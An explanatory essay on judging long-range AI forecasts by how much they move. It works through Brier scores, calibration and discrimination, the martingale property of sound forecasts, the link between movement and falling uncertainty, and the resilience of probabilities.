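# Forecast volatility as a measure of reliability in long-horizon AI forecasts

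## Why a forecast's changes are used to judge it

A forecast of a distant event is usually a probability, such as a 60% chance that AI will do a particular thing by 2040. Forecasters revise these probabilities as news arrives. The amount they change is commonly called forecast volatility, and people often treat it as a clue to how good the forecast is. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have learned a good deal about when that clue is reliable. Their results apply to any subject, but they matter most when there is little other evidence of a forecast's quality.

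The term "AI forecasts" can mean forecasts about AI, chiefly about when it will reach some stated level of ability, or forecasts that AI systems produce on any subject. Either kind may concern an event many years away.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the summer of 2025 it asked them how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. It asked again in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A minister or a university planning around AI cannot wait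 until 2040 to learn which figure was closest, but can already see how the forecasts have changed.

Some distant questions can settle early. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on the same panel, reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. The question would resolve as yes as soon as such a solution was accepted, but it couldn't resolve as no until the deadline.

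One way to avoid waiting for distant outcomes is to score the same forecasters on nearer events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, did this for 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress, superforecasters and the general public most of all. But accuracy on near events may not carry over to distant ones. In 2022 a tournament on threats to humanity collected answers to 172 questions from 169 experts and superforecasters, and the outcomes of 38 are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on those 38 questions and their estimates of the risks up to 2100, so this accuracy cannot settle whose long-run estimate to believe. However, the 38 questions ranged across weapons, energy and AI, and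 accuracy on AI questions alone might be more informative.

### Why old long-range forecasts are hard to check

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. His main finding was that we can learn very little from old forecasting exercises, even though many of their forecasts have come due. He did the research for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation (now Coefficient Giving) that wanted to know how far to rely on long-range forecasts.

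Much of the trouble came from vague wording. A 1964 forecast predicted a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or millions or billions. Another 1964 forecast predicted reliable weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be to count as reliable.

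Even a precisely worded forecast is hard to check if nobody kept the records. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000. Researchers who tried to check this found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000, so they had to guess. They had similar trouble with a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over, because their two sources disagreed substantially and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

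Few of the old forecasters attached probabilities to their predictions. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% confident in each one but badly overconfident if they were 90% confident, so nobody can judge their record without knowing the probabilities. Words such as "likely" are too vague to replace them. In 1961, according to the notes that Open Philanthropy published with Muehlhauser's article, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a landing in Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

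A record of correct forecasts is also hard to judge without knowing how difficult the questions were. Anyone can build up a long run of correct forecasts by predicting that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. To tell whether a record is impressive, we need to know how a simple method would have done on the same questions, such as extrapolating a trend or polling educated people at the time. Muehlhauser found that old forecasting exercises rarely allow this comparison. As far as he could tell, the people who ran or paid for the most prominent exercises had never gone back to check the forecasts.

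Open Philanthropy commissioned a new study, by Mullins (2018), which aimed to evaluate at least 400 long-range forecasts, but it also had a problem. It treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast had described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The study marked it wrong by 13 years because the antennas were already in place in 1972.

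Forecasts about AI share several of these faults. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, Sempere cites a colleague who counted at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). He also points out that some of the questions people care about most, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, can be resolved only when it is too late to use the answer, a problem the forecasters of 1964 did not have.

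### What a score measures

Suppose that at the end of each year from 2026 to 2029, a forecaster states the probability that a certain country will have a law licensing AI developers in force on 31 December 2030. She says 20%, 35%, 30% and then 70%. These four numbers make up a forecast stream, which is the series of probabilities that one forecaster or group gives for the same event over time. The horizon of each forecast is the time left until the outcome is known, so it shrinks from four years to one. In this example, the law is in force on 31 December 2030.

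The usual measure of a probability forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and a forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

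The squaring has a purpose. Take a forecaster who believes the probability is *p* but announces *f*. The score she should expect is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term on the right is zero when *f* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so she does best by reporting what she believes. The second term depends only on how uncertain she is about the event, so it remains however honest she is.

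One settled question is still weak evidence about a forecaster's skill. If the law really had a 20% chance at the end of 2026, then 20% was the right forecast and the score of 0.64 was bad luck. Separating luck from skill requires many questions, so the example now covers ten countries, two of which turn out to have the law. The base rate, the share of cases in which the event happens, is 20%. Three forecasters, Ana, Ben and Carla, each give one probability per country.

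| Forecaster | Probabilities | Brier score (average) | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% for all ten countries | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 50% for four countries, including the two with the law; 0% for the other six | 0.10 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Carla | 60% for the two countries with the law; 40% for the other eight | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Forecasts are calibrated if events given a probability of *p* happen a share *p* of the time. To calculate the calibration error, forecasts are grouped by their stated probability. The error is the squared gap between that probability and the share of the group's events that happened, averaged over all the forecasts. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. It is measured by the squared gap between each group's share and the base rate (the share of all the events that happened),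 also averaged over all the forecasts. The Brier score equals the calibration error, plus the base rate times one minus the base rate (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for these ten countries), minus the discrimination.

Ana is perfectly calibrated, since exactly 20% of the events she gave a 20% chance happened, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which countries to watch. If she restated the base rate every year, her forecasts would never change, so a forecaster can be perfectly steady and perfectly calibrated while knowing nothing about the individual case. Carla has the same Brier score, but she sorts the countries correctly and gives them the wrong probabilities. With enough settled questions, a reader could learn to treat her 60% as a yes and her 40% as a no. Ana's forecasts can't be reinterpreted this way because she gives every country the same probability.

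Statisticians often call calibration "reliability", which can be confusing because a reliable forecast is ordinarily one that deserves to be relied on. Ana's forecasts show that calibration alone is not enough to make a forecast reliable in this sense.

Real long-range forecasts show the same split. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) analyzed probabilities that specialists and generalists gave in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years away. On questions about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, specialists averaged a Brier score of 0.034 and generalists 0.057. Always forecasting the base rate, which was known only in hindsight, would have scored 0.07. The two groups were almost equally well calibrated, with errors of 0.002 and 0.003, and the specialists' advantage came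 from discrimination (0.046 against 0.023). At 25 years, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the cases of proliferation that happened and 9% to those that did not, while generalists gave 52% and 13%.

The specialists had no advantage in forecasting changes to national borders. The samples were also small (13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997), and the researchers had picked slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. Still, this is the kind of evidence that Muehlhauser could not find in 2019, and the last of the questions did not resolve until 2022. It cannot show whether volatility is a good or bad sign, because each forecaster gave probabilities only once, so there are no revisions to examine.

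### Two opposed intuitions

While there is no score, people fall back on the stream, and they read it in two opposite ways.

One intuition is that a forecast that keeps jumping is untrustworthy. The world seldom changes as fast as the forecast does, so much of the jumping must come from the forecaster's mood or from reading too much into the latest news. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach stated levels of ability) sharply closer. Tadepalli (2026) then objected in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that "people are updating too quickly". He argued that the new evidence concerned the automation of AI research and had no bearing on whether that automation would lead to superintelligence, so it could not justify so large a change in the probability of superintelligence.

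Journalists also treat forecast revisions as news. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project says there were substantial errors in news articles about its changed dates. One of these articles had a headline about an expert who "delays" the possible destruction of humanity.

Forecasters know that people judge a forecast by how it changes, and this can affect what they publish. According to *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, weather forecasters believe that consistency from one forecast to the next matters to users' trust, and they can be reluctant to change a forecast when newer and possibly more accurate information comes in. A series of forecasts smoothed in this way looks dependable because it leaves out part of what the forecaster knows.

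The other intuition is that a forecaster whose number never moves is not responding to anything. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, present their revisions as a merit. They had said that they would be "updating in both directions", and they planned to do so every quarter. Every stream ends at 0% or 100%, so the forecaster who began at 20% for the licensing law had to move 80 points by the end of 2030. If she had stayed at 20% until the last day, then either no useful evidence had appeared in four years or she had missed it.

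A good record so far doesn't prove that a forecaster is paying attention, either. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of striking in any year, so the average wait is 50 years. Until it strikes, a forecaster who says 0% every year scores better than one who correctly says 2%.

The two intuitions lead to opposite conclusions when applied to the survey about 2040. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the superforecasters' average moved about twice as far as the experts'. This counts against the superforecasters if movement is a sign of weak judgement, and in their favour if it comes from attention to the evidence. To decide between these readings, one also has to know how much there was to learn in those nine months.

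*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) relates how much a forecast moves to how much uncertainty the forecaster sheds. For a Bayesian, who revises probabilities exactly as the rules of probability require, the two are equal on average. A Bayesian will therefore rarely make large shifts again and again while remaining uncertain, or become very confident with hardly any movement. Moving too much and moving too little, relative to the uncertainty shed, are both real faults.

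## How much a well-founded probability should move

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance of happening within ten years. If she has good reason to expect that she will say 40% next year, she already has good reason to say 40% now. Lin, Sheng and Goel (2021), in *Probability Paths and the Structure of Predictions over Time*, make the same point about rain. If tomorrow's forecast would on average differ from today's, the forecaster would do better to change today's. A forecaster can be quite sure that her probability will change, but she can't have a reason to expect it to rise or fall on average.

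A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its current value. A sound forecaster's probabilities form a martingale, and that property alone lets us work out how much they should move.

### Why sound forecasts form a martingale

Take 300 questions that look alike at the start, each about an event with a ten-year deadline, and suppose that 90 of the events eventually happen. The right starting forecast for each is 30%. After five years a promising sign appears in 100 of the cases, and 60 of those events go on to happen. Of the 200 events without the sign, 30 happen. A forecaster who knows these proportions moves to 60% when she sees the sign and to 15% when she doesn't. The average of her new forecasts is

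(1/3 × 60%) + (2/3 × 15%) = 30%.

It has to come out at 30%, because sorting the questions into two groups does not change the total of 90 events.

*Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (Foster and Stine, 2021) gives the general version, which appears in a 1953 book by the mathematician Joseph Doob. A forecaster's predictions form a martingale if each one is the probability of the event given all the information available at the time, and she never loses information. The information can come from any source and at any pace. Users of the forum LessWrong call the same principle "conservation of expected evidence", according to a comment under *Polarization is not standard Bayesian*.

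The principle concerns the average change, which can be quite different from the most likely change. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. If the chance of a gaffe is 10% a week and two weeks remain, his chance of winning is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. After one week, there is a 90% chance that the forecast will have risen to 90% and a 10% chance that it will have fallen to zero, so the average is still 81%. An observer who looked only at winning campaigns would see the forecast rise every week and might wrongly conclude that the forecaster had been too cautious.

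*Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) applies the same reasoning to mystery novels. If readers rightly give a 90% chance that the butler did it, the butler must be guilty in 90% of such novels. If a novelist always made someone other than the main suspect guilty, her readers would learn to ignore the clues, and their beliefs would not change until the last page.

This assumes that the forecaster's starting probability is correct. Suppose she had started at 50% on the 300 questions and reasoned correctly from there. She would still expect her next forecasts to average 50%, but they would average about 45%, because the promising sign would turn up less often than she expected. When a forecaster starts with the wrong probability, her forecasts drift towards the correct one, and someone who knows the true proportions can predict the drift even though she can't.

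### Movement and the fall in uncertainty

Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a forecast stream. The licensing forecaster went from 20% to 35%, 30% and then 70%, and the outcome counts as a final change to 100%. Her movement was

0.15² + 0.05² + 0.40² + 0.30² = 0.275.

The uncertainty of a probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*). It is 0.25 at 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and zero at 0% or 100%.

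The central result of Augenblick and Rabin is that, between any two dates, a Bayesian's expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. The proof is short. Write *p* for the present forecast and *p*′ for the next one. The movement in this step is (*p*′ − *p*)² and the fall in uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*) − *p*′(1 − *p*′). Excess movement is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty:

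(*p*′ − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) + *p*′(1 − *p*′)

= *p*′² − 2*pp*′ + *p*² − *p* + *p*² + *p*′ − *p*′²

= 2*p*² − 2*pp*′ − *p* + *p*′

= (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′).

When the forecaster's probability is *p*, the factor (2*p* − 1) is known and only *p*′ is unknown. Her forecasts form a martingale, so the expected value of *p*′ is *p*. The expected value of (*p* − *p*′) is therefore zero, and so is the expected excess movement. This is true of every step, whatever came before it, so it is also true of the sum over any number of steps.

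Movement rarely equals the reduction in uncertainty for a single change. A change from 70% to 60% has a movement of 0.01, but uncertainty rises from 0.21 to 0.24, so the excess movement is 0.04. A change from 70% to 80% has the same movement, but uncertainty falls by 0.05, so the excess movement is −0.04. The excess is positive when a forecast moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away. For a sound forecaster, it averages zero.

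At settlement, when the outcome becomes known, the forecast goes to 0% or 100% and no uncertainty remains. The expected movement over a whole stream therefore equals the forecaster's initial uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting probability. For a stream that begins at 20%, this is 0.16.

The licensing forecaster's 0.275 is well above 0.16, but the result is about averages, and one stream can stray a long way from the average without any fault in the forecaster. Foster and Stine simulated 250 sound streams that all began at 75%, where the expected movement is 0.1875. Individual totals ran from almost nothing to far more than that, and even the average of all 250 fell noticeably short of it by chance. (There are limits to how much movement chance can explain in a single stream, and these make statistical tests possible.)

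### Two tosses of a coin

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the result with a forecast of whether two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. The four possible paths are equally likely, so the forecast starts at 25%, and its expected movement should be 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16.

| Tosses | Forecast stream | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
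| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 + 0 = 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 + 0 = 1/16 |

The four movements add up to 12/16, so their average is 3/16, though none of the four paths has exactly that movement.

Expected movement also equals the expected fall in uncertainty for the first toss alone. The toss moves the forecast by 25 points either way, so its movement is always 1/16. Heads puts the forecaster at 50% and raises her uncertainty from 3/16 to 4/16, while tails reduces it to zero. The average is 2/16, so the expected fall is 1/16. Half the time, a forecaster who makes no mistake is less certain after the first toss than before it.

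Now suppose someone tosses the coin twice out of sight and announces both results together. The forecast has a 1/4 chance of rising to 100%, a movement of 9/16, and a 3/4 chance of falling to 0%, a movement of 1/16. The expected movement is 9/64 + 3/64 = 12/64, or 3/16, the same as when the results were announced one at a time.

Augenblick and Rabin point out that the equality still holds if an observer sees the forecasts only on certain dates, or if the forecaster misses a piece of news. In either case, the forecasts look like those of a sound forecaster who received her information in larger pieces. So two sound forecasters who start from the same probability have the same expected movement up to settlement, even if one publishes every month and the other once a year.

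### Why the changes are squared

The changes are squared because the average total of their unsquared sizes depends on whether the news arrives in steps or all at once. When the forecaster sees the coin tosses one at a time, the unsquared changes add up to 75 points if the first toss is heads and 25 points if it is tails, for an average of 50. When she hears both results together, they add up to 75 points with a chance of 1/4 and 25 points with a chance of 3/4, for an average of 37.5. The unsquared total makes the step-by-step forecasts look a third more volatile, though in both cases she starts from the same probability, ends with the same knowledge and makes no mistakes.

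The gap can grow much wider with more steps. *The maximal variation of a bounded martingale* (Mertens and Zamir, 1977) derives the largest expected total of unsquared changes for a martingale that stays between 0 and 1. For a forecast that starts at 50% and takes *n* steps, this maximum is roughly 0.4 × √*n*, so a sound forecaster who revises 100 times could expect her changes to add up to as much as about 400 percentage points. Other ways of releasing news can produce the same expected movement, 0.25, with a far smaller total. In the most suspenseful plot that Ely and colleagues could construct, the reader's belief creeps towards certainty and, on rare occasions, a twist reverses it. Starting from 50%, the expected total of unsquared changes in such a plot approaches 100 points as chapters are added, but never exceeds it.

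Foster and Stine give a second proof of the whole-stream result that makes the role of squaring clear. Call two successive changes *a* and *b*. The square of the total change is

(*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*.

In a martingale the expected value of *b* is zero whatever *a* turned out to be, so the term 2*ab* averages zero. This means that *a*² + *b*² has the same average as (*a* + *b*)², and the argument extends to any number of changes. So to find the expected movement of a whole stream, we need only the expected square of the total change from the starting probability to the outcome. With probability *p* the forecast ends up at 1, a change of 1 − *p*. Otherwise it ends up at 0, a change of *p*. The average square is

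*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

Ely and colleagues call the total a "budget of variance". A mystery novelist can use it evenly across the chapters or all at once, but if readers are to know the culprit by the end, she must on average use exactly that much.

They used the result in 2015 to study entertainment, and credited an early draft by Augenblick and Rabin with the same observation. Augenblick and Rabin found the whole-stream equality in a footnote to Mertens and Zamir's article, where it appears without comment. They added the idea of using it to test whether people revise their beliefs rationally.

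Other measures of movement also work. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) define uncertainty as the loss a person should expect from not knowing the answer when making a decision, and information as the value of news for that decision. Measured this way, the expected fall in uncertainty always equals the expected amount of information. Squared changes and *p*(1 − *p*) are one such pair of measures. Another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive forecasts and entropy. But Frankel and Kamenica also show that the absolute difference between the old and new probabilities is not the value of news in any decision.

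### Forecasts of a date

Many forecasts about technology give a year instead of a probability. Unlike a probability, a year doesn't by itself determine how uncertain the forecaster is. Augenblick and Rabin prove a similar result for forecasts of an expected value, with the variance (the expected squared distance from the mean) in place of *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose a forecaster expects a technology to arrive in 2040 on average, with a standard deviation of 10 years. Her variance is 100, so the squared changes in her expected year should add up to 100, on average, by the time the technology arrives. With a standard deviation of 20 years, they should add up to 400.

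An outsider can't conclude that a series of expected years has moved too much without some idea of the spread. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series, however much it moves, could be the likely result of sound reasoning in some situation.

Median years are even harder to judge, because they need not form a martingale. Suppose a technology has a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2050, so a forecaster's median is 2030. If she will learn the true date tomorrow, her median then has a 60% chance of being 2030 and a 40% chance of being 2050, which averages to 2038. She can correctly predict that her median will move eight years later on average, even though nothing is wrong with her present median.

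### What movement has to do with accuracy

The last change in a stream of forecasts occurs at settlement, when the probability moves from the final forecast to the outcome (0 or 1). The square of that change is the final forecast's Brier score, which links movement to accuracy.

Imagine that a sound forecaster stops revising at time *t* and waits for the outcome. Her whole movement is then the movement up to *t* plus the Brier score of her forecast at *t*. On average these add up to the uncertainty she started with, so

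expected Brier score at *t* = starting uncertainty − expected movement up to *t*.

The more a sound forecaster can expect her probability to have moved by a given date, the more accurate she can expect it to be on that date.

Dora and Emil both face one of the 300 ten-year questions and both start at 30%, with an uncertainty of 0.21. Dora follows the subject closely enough to notice the promising sign after five years. She moves to 60% if she sees it (a chance of 1/3) and to 15% if she doesn't (a chance of 2/3). Her expected movement is

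(1/3 × 0.30²) + (2/3 × 0.15²) = 0.03 + 0.015 = 0.045,

and her expected Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.165. We can check this from her new forecasts, since a calibrated forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.24 and one of 15% has an expected score of 0.1275:

(1/3 × 0.24) + (2/3 × 0.1275) = 0.08 + 0.085 = 0.165.

Emil cannot see the sign, so he stays at 30% and his expected score stays at 0.21. Both are calibrated, but Dora is the better forecaster. Before settlement, the only visible difference between them is that she has changed her forecast.

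Dora can still do worse than Emil on a single question. In 40 of the 300 cases she goes up to 60% and the event does not happen, and in 30 she goes down to 15% and it does. Emil's constant 30% is closer to the outcome than her forecast in those 70 cases (23%), and a critic who looked only at them would say she had overreacted.

The link also explains where discrimination comes from. Suppose Ben, who gave 50% to four of the ten countries and 0% to the rest, had started with 20% for all of them, as Ana did. Four of his forecasts would then have moved by 30 points and six by 20, an average movement of (4 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.06. This equals both his discrimination and the gap between Ana's Brier score of 0.16 and his 0.10. Carla, with her 60% and 40%, would have moved slightly more, by 0.064 on average, without improving on Ana's score. The formula does not apply to her because she is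 badly calibrated.

A forecaster can easily move without learning anything. Suppose Emil wants to seem as alert as Dora, so after five years he tosses a coin and moves his forecast from 30% to 45% on heads or 15% on tails. His average forecast is still 30%. His movement is 0.15² = 0.0225, and his apparent uncertainty falls by 0.0225 on average, so this step satisfies the equality exactly. But the event has a 30% chance whichever way the coin lands, so his expected Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.2325. The fault shows up only at settlement, when his expected total movement reaches 0.0225 + 0.2325 = 0.255 instead of 0.21. Until then, an outsider who sees only the forecasts cannot tell his movement from Dora's.

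Even when each forecast is calibrated on its own, movement may not reflect learning. Augenblick and Rabin describe a person who bases every forecast on the latest signal and forgets all the earlier ones. Events she gives a 75% chance happen 75% of the time, but she can go back and forth for years, adding to her movement each time, without becoming more accurate. Dora's movement counts as learning because her forecasts are calibrated and she keeps what she has learned.

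### When the movement comes

If Emil leaves the coin alone, he has the same total expected movement as Dora. At settlement, his forecast has a 30% chance of going from 30% to 100% and a 70% chance of going to 0%, so the expected square of that last change is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Dora's expected movement is 0.045 after five years and 0.165 at settlement, which also adds up to 0.21. The starting probability fixes the expected total. The timing of information and whether the forecaster notices it affect only how that total is spread over the ten years.

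The timing of the movement matters a good deal to anyone who uses the forecasts. If the promising sign appeared after one year, Dora's expected score would be 0.165 for nine of the ten years. If it appeared after nine years, her expected total movement would be the same, but until then her forecast would be no better than Emil's.

Forecasts of rain in Australia show how much the timing of forecast movement can vary. Lin and colleagues made daily forecasts for a number of cities, starting a week before the target date, and picked out those that began near 35%. In both summer and winter, the average forecast stayed at about 35% on every later day, as it should in a martingale. Individual summer forecasts moved up or down each day, while winter forecasts hardly changed until just before the target date. The squared changes in a sound forecast that begins at 35% have an expected total of 0.35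 × 0.65, or about 0.23, in either season, so most of the movement in the winter forecasts came near the target date. After three days, the summer forecasts would be more volatile than the winter ones, but if both sets were sound, they would also be more accurate.

How early a forecast starts to move depends on how long the effects of present events last. Foster and Stine simulated a quantity that kept 80% of its value from one step to the next and received a random shock at each one. They tracked the probability that it would be below a certain level at step 40. The probability started at about 73% and hardly changed for about 25 steps, although the quantity crossed the level several times, because the effects of those early shocks would have faded almost completely by step 40. When the quantity kept 99.5% of its value instead, even the earliest shocks affected the outcome, and the forecast's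 movement accumulated at a nearly even rate from the start.

Knowing when a forecast is likely to move can be useful in itself. Lin and colleagues give the example of someone planning a weekend picnic who wants to send invitations early, but not for a wet day. If she sees a 35% chance of rain in summer, she may do well to wait a day, because the forecast will probably have changed by then. In winter she is unlikely to learn much by waiting another day, so she may as well send the invitations now.

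## Stability that comes from plenty of evidence

A forecast may hold steady because the forecaster already has most of the evidence she is likely to get. Philosophers call a probability resilient if further evidence is unlikely to change it much. Resilience is the best reason to treat a steady forecast as a good one.

### Two coins at 50%

*Credal resilience*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two coins. Someone has tossed one coin thousands of times and found it fair. Nobody has tested the other, which may be biased, though there is no more reason to suspect a bias towards heads than towards tails. The right probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both. If each coin then lands heads four times in a row, the probability should stay close to 50% for the tested coin and rise for the untested one.

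To work out how far it should rise, we need an assumption about the untested coin. Call the share of heads it would produce in the long run its bias. A common assumption is a uniform prior, which treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the first toss. The chance of heads on the first toss is then the average bias, 1/2, and the chance of two heads in a row is the average of the squared bias, 1/3. The probability of a second head, given a first, is therefore

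(1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

More generally, after *k* heads in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. Four heads in a row raise this probability from 50% to 5/6, or 83%, for an untested coin, but only from 50% to 50.02% for a coin that has already landed heads 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses. The table gives the effect of a single extra head.

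| Earlier tosses, half of them heads | Probability of heads after one more head |
|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 60.0% |
| 10 | 53.8% |
| 100 | 50.5% |
| 10,000 | 50.005% |

Now suppose the forecast is about one particular toss a year from now, and the forecaster can practise with both coins until then. Both forecasts start at 50%, so both have an expected total movement of 0.25. For the tested coin, nearly all of that movement comes when the chosen toss lands. For the untested coin, enough practice tosses will reveal the bias, and learning it produces an expected movement of 1/12 (the variance of the uniform prior), a third of the total. Her expected Brier score for that coin falls from 1/4 to 1/6, while her score for the tested coin stays at 1/4 (lower is better). The thousands of earlier tosses of the tested coin make its 50% forecast well founded, but they don't make it more accurate about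 a single toss.

The EA Forum entry adds that new information is usually worth more when resilience is low. Suppose she can bet £50 at even odds on either side of a coin. If she first watches one toss of the untested coin and bets on the side that came up, she wins with probability 2/3 and makes an average profit of £16.67. Watching one toss of the tested coin is worth half a penny.

A Bayesian would say that the two coins are equally good for an immediate bet. Hill (2019) disagrees in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*. He compares an urn after two draws with another after a million draws, where half the balls drawn from each were black. Many people prefer to bet on the second urn, and Hill thinks this is reasonable. He argues that people should have more confidence in a belief before acting on it when the stakes are higher.

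### Popper's puzzle about ideal evidence

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made a similar comparison in the nineteenth century. If half the beans sampled from a bag are red, we can be more confident that half the bag is red when the sample has 1,000 beans than when it has two. John Maynard Keynes later called the amount of relevant evidence the "weight" of an argument, and distinguished it from the probability that the evidence supports. According to Peden's *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"* (2018), Keynes doubted that anyone could measure weight and was unsure what practical difference it should make.

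In 1958 the philosopher Karl Popper used this difference to attack the view that a probability is a degree of rational belief. *Bayesian issues in the 1950s* (Stigler, 2024) retraces the dispute. Popper imagined a penny for which we have no statistics, so our probability of heads on some future toss is 1/2. We then receive a report of a million tosses, in which heads came up 500,000 times, give or take 20. Our probability is still 1/2, so Popper argued that the theory must treat the report as irrelevant to the toss. A million recorded tosses would then justify the same degree of belief as no evidence.

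The statistician Jimmie Savage wrote to Popper that he saw no paradox. The probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 for someone who has read the report, but higher for someone who knows nothing about the coin (1/3 with a uniform prior), because a first head would be a reason to expect a second. Popper wrote back without answering this point, and reprinted his argument essentially unchanged in 1959.

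Stigler argues that Popper mistakenly looked only at the average of the beliefs about the coin's bias and ignored their spread. With a uniform prior, the standard deviation of the bias falls from 29 percentage points before any tosses to 0.05 points after a million evenly split tosses.

Popper was right that a single probability cannot convey both which way the evidence points and how much of it there is. But the weight of the evidence appears in the same person's other probabilities, such as the probability of heads given that the last toss was heads. Savage's reply relies on these, so it avoids adding a second measure, which Popper thought would mean giving up the idea that rational belief lies on a single scale. Keynes's theory can also handle the puzzle. O'Donnell (1992) shows that, with a small addition to Keynes's definition of irrelevance, evidence can be relevant and add weight even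 when it leaves the probability unchanged.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed the idea in *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity* (1977). The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains that a probability is resilient in Skyrms's sense if it stays the same when we take further information into account. In *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), the philosopher James Joyce connected resilience to weight, arguing that weighty evidence concentrates belief on a few hypotheses about the chance of an event and makes those beliefs more stable as new data arrive. For example, a forecaster who has seen 10,000 tosses of the tested coin is nearly sure that its bias is within a point or so of 50%.

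### Saying how far a forecast might move

Forecasters can report resilience directly. Many people who are unsure of an estimate round it or use a vague phrase to avoid sounding too precise. Lewis, in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues that this loses information. If a forecaster's best guess is a 12% chance of famine in South Sudan this year, rounding it to 10% introduces an error of one sixth into any later calculation that uses it. Lewis suggests she say 12% and add that she would expect her estimate to move by 6 points with another five hours of work. She could also compare herself with better forecasters, for instance by giving a range she is 95% sure would contain the median forecast of a group of superforecasters.

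Some research on forecasting tournaments suggests that most people gain little from making precise forecasts. Rounding to the nearest 10% did not measurably harm ordinary forecasters' scores, though it did harm those of superforecasters. Lewis replies that the loss for ordinary forecasters was probably real but too small to detect. Even if he is wrong, readers couldn't tell from a rounded number how much the forecast might change, since people also use round numbers when they mean them exactly.

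A forecast of 12% has an uncertainty of 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.106, which is also the total squared movement a sound forecaster should expect. The move Lewis describes after five hours of work, 6 points in either direction, has a squared size of 0.0036, or only about 3% of that total. Lewis contrasts this with a guess about whether it is before noon in a place he has never heard of. That guess might start at 50% and go almost to 0% or 100% after a few seconds online, which would remove nearly all of its uncertainty.

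A forecaster's prediction of how much extra work would change her forecast is useful for long-range questions because she can check it without waiting for the event. If she has made fifty such predictions, she can do the extra work on each question and compare the actual changes with the predicted ones. This comparison shows whether she knows how settled her opinions are, but not whether they are correct. She could also pass the check dishonestly by moving each forecast by the amount she predicted.

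### What a steady forecast leaves open

Suppose an outsider sees only a forecast of heads that has stayed at 50% for a year. It could be for the tested coin, or for the untested coin if nobody tossed it that year. In the second case the forecaster knows nothing about the coin's bias, yet she was right to expect no change. Low expected movement can mean that she already knows a great deal or is about to learn very little, and the forecasts look the same either way.

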